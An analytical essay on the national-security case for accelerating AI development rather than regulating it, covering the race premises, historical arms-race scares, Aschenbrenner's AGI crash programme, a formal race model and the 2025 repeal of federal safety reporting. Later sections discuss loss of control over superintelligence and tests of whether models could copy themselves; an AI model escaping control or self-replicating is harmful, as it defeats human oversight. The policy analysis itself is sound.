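# National security as an argument for accelerating AI development rather than regulating it

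## What the argument says and what it depends on

The acceleration argument is that national security requires fast AI development and therefore few rules on it. Officials and companies make it mostly in the United States, nearly always with China as the rival. Since 2022 they have used it against safety testing, reporting requirements, state AI laws and limits on training models with copyrighted work. Few of their opponents deny that AI matters to security, but the two sides disagree about what that means for regulation.

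Politicians usually state the argument in a sentence. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, wanted to beat China by innovating faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The investor Marc Andreessen, whose essay against AI safety regulation appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not.

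American Global Strategies, a geopolitical advisory firm that draws on former senior US officials, makes the argument at length in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. The firm expects AI to reshape productivity, intelligence work and weapons all at once. It argues that a commander who combines sensor and satellite data sooner than the enemy has the advantage, and that an intelligence agency whose models are trained on narrower data than the adversary's will miss threats. It also argues that China is closing the gap, with low production costs, half the world's AI engineers, free open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter them) and industries that the firm calls "paradoxically very lightly regulated". In the firm's view, the United States already takes too long and pays too much to build anything, and special rules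 for AI would add to the delay and expense.

The firm accepts regulation as long as it does not hinder innovation. It wants Congress to write one federal framework that would override state laws on the same subject (preemption), and to pause conflicting state rules for five to ten years.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The slogans and the long version of the argument depend on the same four premises. These premises concern frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the rules that might slow their developers.

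1. Lasting lead: being ahead in AI matters, and the advantage lasts long enough to use.
2. Cost in speed: safety rules slow developers enough to put the lead at risk.
3. Unrestrained rival: the rival will not restrain its own AI development, whatever one's own country does.
4. Net security gain: the speed gained by dropping a rule adds more security than the rule did.

The conclusion is that the government should drop the rule, or never adopt it.

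A hypothetical case shows why the argument needs all four premises. Suppose a law makes American developers test each frontier model for two months before release. If a rival will catch up quickly either way, scrapping the law gives the United States only a brief lead that may be useless. If developers can run the tests while they finish the product, scrapping the law saves almost no time. If Chinese regulators also hold back Chinese models for two months, the gap between the countries stays the same. And if the tests would have caught a model that helps people make a pathogen, the two-month delay was well worth it.

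The premise that a lead would last is also in tension with the premise that regulation slows development enough to matter. If Chinese developers need three years to match an American model, two months of testing barely reduces the lead. If they need only three months, testing uses up most of the lead, but there was little lead to protect. The two premises are easy to reconcile only if the contest is close now and something later turns a small lead into a large one.

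Advocates give two reasons why a lead in AI might last. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough to improve themselves and the gains compound. Hopes of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, usually rest on this. The law professors Arbel and Tokson treat it as a potential case for a durable lead but doubt it, because returns on technical effort normally diminish and because hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would limit the pace. The second reason would take effect more slowly. American Global Strategies expects countries that build on one side's chips, cloud services and models to end up bound to that side's standards. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI products show few network effects, which keep people on a service because everyone else uses it, and that users switch models for price or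 convenience. They grant that there are strong arguments on both sides.

The more modest claim that America only needs to avoid falling behind has the same difficulty. If leads in AI fade within months, a Chinese lead would fade too, and the harm to America would depend on what happened before it did. That harm might be great if America expects a war over Taiwan. But then the argument is about a particular weapon at a particular moment, and it no longer applies to AI rules in general.

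### Abiri's three assumptions, and the fourth

This list extends a shorter one in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025, revised 2026) by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* identifies durable lead, low drag and net security benefit as the three assumptions behind what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Despite its name, "low drag" is the assumption that rules slow development heavily. Abiri sets aside whether "arms race" is a fair description and asks only whether deregulation delivers the security its supporters promise.

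Abiri writes that a lead in AI might last because data centres are enormously expensive, China has limited access to chips, and customers have trouble leaving a platform. Falling costs, open publication, leaks and researchers who change employers all work against it. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on craft knowledge that can't be learned from papers. Part of the American lead in AI depends on those chip-making machines.

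Abiri concedes that the trade might be rational if a single year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence.

The evidence on how much regulation slows development is weaker, and it comes mostly from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator ran a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, that cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median US review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and fixed deadlines. These figures compare good review with bad review, but an advocate of acceleration wants a comparison with no review, and ten months is a very long time in AI. Abiri admits that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs and fell hardest on small banks. The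 evidence does support the narrower but useful claim that the burden of a rule depends on its design and can't be inferred from the fact that the rule exists.

Abiri assesses the net security benefit of deregulation over three periods: disinformation and hacking now, help with biological weapons within a few years, and later the possibility of AI systems that nobody controls. Abiri argues that in each period, deregulation removes protection against these dangers as well as the delay that regulation causes. This is persuasive for dangers from models that American companies build and sell, but less so for dangers from a Chinese open-weight model, which an American testing law would not cover.

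Abiri makes no separate assumption about the rival's conduct but discusses it under low drag, citing China's binding rules of 2023 against the claim that Chinese companies work without constraint. A footnote there quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who complained in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

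The assumption that China will not restrain its own developers should be a separate premise, because it can be false even if the others are true. China might already restrain them for its own reasons, or it might do so if the United States did, in which case the two countries could reach an agreement instead of racing. Knowing what an American rule costs American firms does not settle either possibility. That requires evidence about Chinese regulators and about whether each side could check that the other was complying. American officials have tended to treat the matter as settled. Abiri reports that they rejected proposals for a global pause on the ground that authoritarian competitors would ignore it.

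The premise that China will not slow down can also be self-fulfilling. International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and prompt a response that leaves both less safe. If the United States drops its AI rules because it believes China will not slow down, Chinese officials have another reason to keep going.

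### It matters which rule

Whether the premises hold depends on the rule in question, so the argument is much stronger against some rules than against others. Advocates, however, tend to speak of regulation in general.

The argument is weak against reporting duties. A company that must send its test results to the government can often release the model on the same day, so reporting takes only some staff time, and the government learns what the technology can do. The argument is stronger against required testing before release, which can delay a product. But a test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is itself a security measure, so the argument then depends entirely on whether skipping the test would bring a net security gain. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. Even companies that invoke the race want this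 kind of testing capacity. Abiri notes that in their 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed for partnership with federal agencies on assessing powerful models.

Liability makes a developer pay after harm has occurred. It imposes no waiting period, so any delay comes from the developer's own caution. Abiri thinks uncertainty about liability paralyses companies more than clear rules would. If so, companies could develop AI faster under a clear statute than with no statute.

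The security case is easier to make for relaxing copyright. American Global Strategies wants training on copyrighted work to remain lawful as "fair use", because adversaries face no such limits. Copyright was never a security measure, so relaxing it gives up no security, and the net gain is easy to show if the limits do slow developers. Authors and publishers would lose out, and the acceleration argument doesn't cover what they are owed.

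Complying with fifty state regimes may well cost more than complying with one national law. That is a reason for federal preemption of state laws, and it applies equally whether the national law is strict or lenient.

In the case of chip export controls, the national security argument favours regulation. Export controls are legal limits on selling or giving access to goods or technology abroad, or to foreign nationals. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's compute, the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. These controls burden American chip companies, but their purpose is to slow China. Anyone who believes the United States can hold a lasting lead therefore has a reason to keep the controls and, if they oppose them, must explain why selling chips to China would protect that lead better.

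### Earlier rivals

The argument relies on judgments about a rival that keeps secrets. Three earlier episodes show how such judgments by Americans turned out.

The "missile gap" was the belief, from about 1957, that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. An estimate in force at the start of 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1961. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and estimated about 50. Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design, while their propaganda suggested a large force. The CIA's *What was the Missile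 Gap?* describes the old estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous" and credits aerial and satellite photography with the correction. The Soviet threat was real, but much of it was to Europe. The same 1961 estimate counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets there.

In the 1980s the rival was Japan, whose government began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. Americans feared that Japan would overtake their computer industry, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) asked for about $600 million over five years to build an autonomous vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles, and promised large gains in "our national security and our economic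 strength".

The fear about Japan proved wrong, but the American money spent because of it was not all wasted. Japan's project ended in 1992. A New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* put the cost at $400 million and noted that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The computer industry had gone in another direction. The American programme cost about $1 billion over ten years, and its goals kept changing. John Alic reviewed a history of the programme for Issues in Science and Technology in 2003. In that review, *Computer technology*, he found few civilian products but thought it misleading to call the programme a failure.

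The outcome of the third episode is not yet known. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, approved a report of about 750 pages. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included Oracle's Safra Catz, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Amazon's Andy Jassy, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. Halfway through that period, Chinese developers have come much closer, but American companies still lead.

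In each of these cases, people used the fear mainly to argue for spending. The missile gap was used to justify building missiles. The 2021 commission wanted more research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI budget and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The argument for less regulation came largely from technology companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) listed antitrust and data privacy among the areas where industry and security officials were using the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, Meta put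 over $85 million into a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

The financial interests behind the argument are a good reason to check its premises, but they aren't evidence that the premises are false. There are interests on the other side too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research centres that helped shape the case for chip controls.

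### Four positions

The first camp, which includes Cruz, Andreessen, Sacks and American Global Strategies, wants to accelerate AI development with few rules. Their argument depends on all four premises. Most of them also doubt that export controls work. For Sacks, victory means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so he sees selling chips abroad, even to China, as part of winning.

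A second camp would accelerate at home but deny chips to China. Many Biden officials held this view, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set it out in a 2024 essay proposing that allied democracies build quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. People in this camp often expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, within years. Their argument depends most heavily on the lead lasting. It depends less on the claim that rules slow development too much, since a country that slows its rival has time for some caution. The Biden administration combined chip controls with safety reporting.

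Abiri represents those who want to regulate AI for the sake of security. They accept that AI is a security matter and that rivals are dangerous, but deny that accelerating AI development rather than regulating it makes a country safer overall. If models can help make weapons or spread propaganda, they argue, the rules that limit such uses are part of the country's defences. Their hardest problem is models built beyond the reach of those rules.

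Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race, arguing that AI has no finish line short of one country permanently disabling the other. They think an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any major industry, and should be weighed against its downsides in the ordinary way. Transformer supports their view with evidence about China. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading applications through the economy, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a state-led AGI effort would require. The missile gap is a reason not to assume, without evidence, that a rival's ambitions are either large or small. Still, American Global Strategies could drop the word "race" and keep most of its case, because armies fight with what they have when a war starts, and a country can be behind at that point even in a contest with no end.

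## The proposal for a government crash programme to build AGI first, 2024

Arbel and Tokson deny that AI has a finish line, but two American proposals of 2024 assumed that AGI was one and that the first country to reach it would gain a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in June in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, issued its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was a programme to build AGI, similar to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

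The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an edge large enough to bring "complete world domination", according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. People who favour a race usually claim less. Dario Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority". The United States has that over North Korea and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons, so gaining such superiority would not end the race. Aschenbrenner, however, defends something close to Bostrom's version.

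### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, he expects an "intelligence explosion" that leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The country that owned it would have billions of automated scientists working day and night. In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years, while robot factories produce weapons in numbers no rival could match.

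He cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence that such a lead would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, or only months if the intelligence explosion is fast. He extends the argument to nuclear weapons, saying that better sensors would find missile submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

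The Gulf War only partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because the coalition won with weapons that it had already built in quantity and trained its soldiers to use. A country with brilliant weapon designs and a lead of a few months would still have to test and manufacture the weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a nuclear power could protect its forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on any network, which makes them hard to disrupt by hacking. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, but he replies that superhuman hackers might shut down an enemy's forces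 before the new weapons were ready. Hacking is the part of his case that could most plausibly work within months, but it would be least effective against an offline arsenal.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were no better than those of America's second-tier labs, but that China could catch up if its leaders decided to try. Chinese factories could already make AI chips with perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. In ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. Spies could steal the algorithms and trained models, since one researcher could explain the key algorithms in an hour's phone call and a trained model is just a file that can be copied. He therefore wanted American labs to lock down their secrets at once.

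He also wanted the lead for the sake of safety. With a lead of two months, he wrote, the United States would rush through the intelligence explosion with no margin for error. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, perhaps by stopping for six months to check that it could still control its systems. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer to share the benefits and not interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted safety rules and gave up superintelligence projects. He called a treaty before that point "fanciful" because each side would gain too much by cheating if a few months' lead decided everything.

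In a companion essay, *The Project*, he predicted that the American government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, under something like a defence contract, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that no startup could keep out Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon ever made. He thought ordinary safety regulation was too slow for a crisis that would change every week. His alternative was far more intrusive than any AI law under debate, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave.

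In December 2026 the leading labs are still separate private companies. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where the government has loosened export controls instead of tightening security as he expected. Lawfare noted in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis, which gave him a reason to promote it but also to want it to be right.

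### The Commission's recommendation

All 12 members of the Commission voted for the report. The members' first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Neither step would repeal or weaken a safety rule.

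The supporting chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It also described rapid Chinese progress and heavy investment, including in autonomous vehicles and data processing for the military. The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages "will tip the balance of power in its favor". This is good evidence that China is a serious competitor, but the case for a crash programme also needs evidence that AGI is within reach and that whoever gets it first keeps the advantage.

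In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the passages that recommend the race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support him. Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as a description of OpenAI as "a closed model", and an inconsistency in the definition of AGI. The commissioners defined it as systems "as good as or better than" people that would also surpass the best human minds at every task. A system that only equals people would meet the first condition but not the second, so a programme manager could not tell when the work was done.

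Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it in an interview with Axios, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. Some caution is sensible when a rival keeps secrets, but no discovery about China could count against this argument, and Americans who believed in the missile gap could have used it too. On the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. That is a reason to prefer American ownership of an AGI that somebody can control, but ownership hardly matters if nobody can control it.

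Like most of the earlier scares, this one led to a request for money. Kuiken had contracts in mind, and his colleague Randall Schriver thought the new administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" in this field. The case for the crash programme depends almost entirely on the premise that the lead from building AGI first would last. It relies little on the premise that safety rules slow development too much, so politicians who cite the race to AGI as a reason to drop those rules have to argue for that second premise separately.

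The Trump administration's executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 also compared its programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it did not set out to build AGI or merge the labs. It directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers could train scientific models and run AI agents to speed up discovery in fields such as energy, biotechnology and materials. A president can't appropriate the money for a crash programme by executive order.

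The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since widened its focus. Its staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese advantage that owes little to the most advanced models. Chinese companies use cheap open models in factories across the country, and the factories generate industrial data that foreign rivals lack. *Two Loops* warns that limits on China's computing power may not prevent this. An American AGI project would not obviously prevent it either, unless AGI turned out to be as decisive as Aschenbrenner thinks.

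### A model of the race

Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead can allow time for safety had a mathematical version more than a decade before his essay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a contest between teams to build the first transformative AI.

1. Chance gives each team a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
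3. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

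If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader ends up with a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.4, the follower's is 1.2 and the enmity is 0.8. If both take full precautions, the leader wins by 0.4 to 0.2, an outcome the follower values at only 0.2. The follower therefore cuts its safety to just under 0.8, which lets it win with an almost 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The leader has to cut too, and the cutting continues until the follower has nothing more to gain, which happens when the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. To win from there, the follower would have to go below 0.05, for an expected value of at most 0.05, and letting the leader win is worth the same (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). The race therefore ends with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Both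 teams would have been better off if both had taken full precautions, the leader with 1 instead of 0.25 and the follower with 0.2 instead of 0.05.

Changing the lead or the enmity changes the result:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 or more | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

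This supports Aschenbrenner's point that a leader can take every precaution if it is far enough ahead, but very few if it is barely ahead. It also supports his critics, because halving the enmity cuts the risk from 75 to 50 per cent with no change in the lead. If Washington announces a crash programme and Beijing responds with its own, the enmity will probably increase and the lead may not grow at all.

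In the model, the acceleration argument against a safety rule is right when the race is close and the rule binds only the leader. In the first row of the table, if a law holds only the leader to a safety level of at least 0.5, the follower can win with a level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster falls slightly, to about 70 per cent, but the rival gets the AI. If the same law binds both teams, the follower can't go below 0.5, so the leader can choose almost 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster then drops to about 30 per cent. A leader with an advantage of 0.8 or more would lose nothing by being the only team bound by the law. An official who believes that America is far ahead therefore has little reason to fear American safety rules, while one who believes the race is close has a strong reason to want rules that also bind China.

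Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when teams' capabilities are random, and found that more information can increase it. With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.8, the risk is 35 per cent if each team knows the other's capability, 27 per cent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even that. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take risks. More competitors also increase the danger. With five teams that know one another's capabilities, the risk rises from 35 to 60 per cent.

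These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody knows what number in the model corresponds to a two-month lead, and real precautions do not all slow development at a fixed rate. The model also leaves out everything a rival could do apart from working faster, such as stealing the leader's work or attacking the leader.

### Whether the winner stays ahead

Theft and imitation would shrink the lead that the safety budget depends on. Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Companies now publish less, but a competitor can still cheaply copy a better model's abilities by training its own model on that model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than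 16 million exchanges with its models.

One step in building the atomic bomb, producing enriched uranium and plutonium, was very hard to copy. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks what the equivalent would be for AGI. The software that turns a model into a working agent is a poor candidate, since a few engineers at the author's own startup built an effective version in a few months. Advanced chips are a much better candidate, but a country can deny them to a rival without a crash programme. Anthropic argues similarly in *2028 AI leadership* that the democracies' main task is "to avoid squandering our advantage". Secrecy would be harder to arrange than a chip ban. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which Chinese intelligence could compromise. A secret project would first have to spend time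 finding other suppliers.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that recursive self-improvement would turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. If AI systems doubled their research ability every three months, a rival six months behind would have a quarter of the leader's ability for as long as the doubling continued. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, the same rival would have about 70 per cent. Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that the gains would compound for long, expect something like the slower case. But in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

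Even in the fast case the rival is never more than six months behind, and its systems will eventually be able to do what the leader's can do now, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. Arbel and Tokson think the race ends only when the rival is permanently disabled, which would take conquest, the destruction of its AI research or a credible threat of annihilation. Aschenbrenner hopes an offer will be enough, but he expects China to accept because it would know it had lost, so the offer works only if the threat behind it is credible. A government that wants this result is planning to coerce a nuclear power, which the Commission's recommendation did not ask Congress to consider.

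### What a losing rival would do

If a decisive advantage is possible and Chinese leaders believe in it, they will not wait to lose. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made this objection in *The Manhattan Trap*, whose subtitle calls a race to superintelligence "self-defeating". The belief that the first country to finish will dominate the other gives American officials a reason to build, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to attack the American project before it is finished.

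In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to success, by hacking it or, at worst, by striking its data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned in 2021 of China overtaking the United States, so at least one of the idea's proponents takes the Chinese threat seriously. Aschenbrenner accepts part of the argument. In a footnote he predicts "a big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters before one side gains a permanent lead.

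Whether sabotage would happen is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that hacking would do enough damage, and they find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over software that looks harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop. But American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was in an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for a crisis to start.

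Deterrence by sabotage also requires a government to know how close its rival is to AGI, so that it can time its attack. Nuclear planners could count missiles, but satellites can't show progress in algorithms, and the secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants for American labs would leave Beijing unsure how far they had got. A government might attack too early out of fear, or be too complacent to attack at all.

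The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes the other side in *Racing toward clarity*, arguing that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues themselves grant that AGI might be less prone than human leaders to emotion and misjudgment, and so might prevent wars that begin by mistake. It might also help countries monitor arms agreements. But those benefits come only after AGI exists and both sides trust it, and the danger of attack comes before then. Faster development would help if it shortened this dangerous period, but would do harm if it gave each government less time to understand what the other was building, or persuaded them to leave more military decisions to AI before it was reliable.

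### Losing control

A country might also win the race and still lose control of the AGI it built. Making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend is called alignment, and researchers have not solved it for today's models. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race would leave less time for this work and draw people and money away from it. They also thought that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, in which case a country would take the risks of a race for little gain. Both also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

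The three authors consider loss of control worse than two older dangers, being overtaken and starting a war. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials would revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the race model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity of 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues left values above 1 out of their calculations because a team that hates its rival that much would prefer a disaster to the rival's success.

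Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the race will happen whatever America does, so the only way to gain time for alignment is to be well ahead. The model supports this argument, provided the winner chooses to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could serve a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. Yet he also warns that superintelligence would let a ruler replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, and officers' refusals would then offer no protection.

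Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that learns how to align advanced AI should give the method away, which would not require either side to trust the other. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, since the damage would not stop at the border. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties does not apply here, because sharing a method requires no inspectors and a rival gains nothing by cheating. But unlike these locks, which do not make a warhead more powerful, some methods of making AI follow instructions also make it more useful. A government that believed a few months' lead would be decisive might keep those methods to itself.

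## The repeal of federal safety reporting and the AI Action Plan, 2025

The crash programme would have spent public money without changing safety rules. In January 2025 the argument against those rules became federal policy, when President Trump repealed the order that required developers to report their largest training runs and their safety tests to the government. Six months later his administration published an AI strategy called "Winning the Race".

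### What Biden's order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to check that industry can supply the national defence. The order, whose text is on GovInfo, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The company had to report:

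- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and what it had done in response.

Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or manipulate events, and whether it could copy itself.

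The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about 12 days to train a model at the higher threshold.

Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described the order's reporting requirement as a duty to share test results before releasing a model. The reporting section set no such deadline and called for reports "on an ongoing basis". It did not require a company to run a test, wait for approval or hold back a dangerous model.

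The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would email the department about any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. Officials thought that at most 15 companies crossed the thresholds, and they estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. That is about two and a half full-time jobs across the industry, or 25 if the department underestimated the burden tenfold.

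The department also defended the reports as a security measure. Officials wanted to know whether arms makers could rely on the models, whether hackers could disable them, and what weapons an adversary might build with their help. They also wanted the information to help decide whether to "stimulate development" of models that the defence industry lacked.

There were two reasonable objections to reporting. One was that it would lead to stricter rules. Biden's order did ask the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training and release of models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The other was that a government file of training plans and data-centre locations would be a valuable target for foreign spies. Commerce officials called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

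### What the repeal removed

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, this ended companies' duty to submit safety-test results and stopped work on the proposed rule. Agencies had already finished much of the other work Biden ordered, and their guidance would probably stay in place unless they replaced it. The Defense Production Act also stayed in force, so a later president could send out the survey again.

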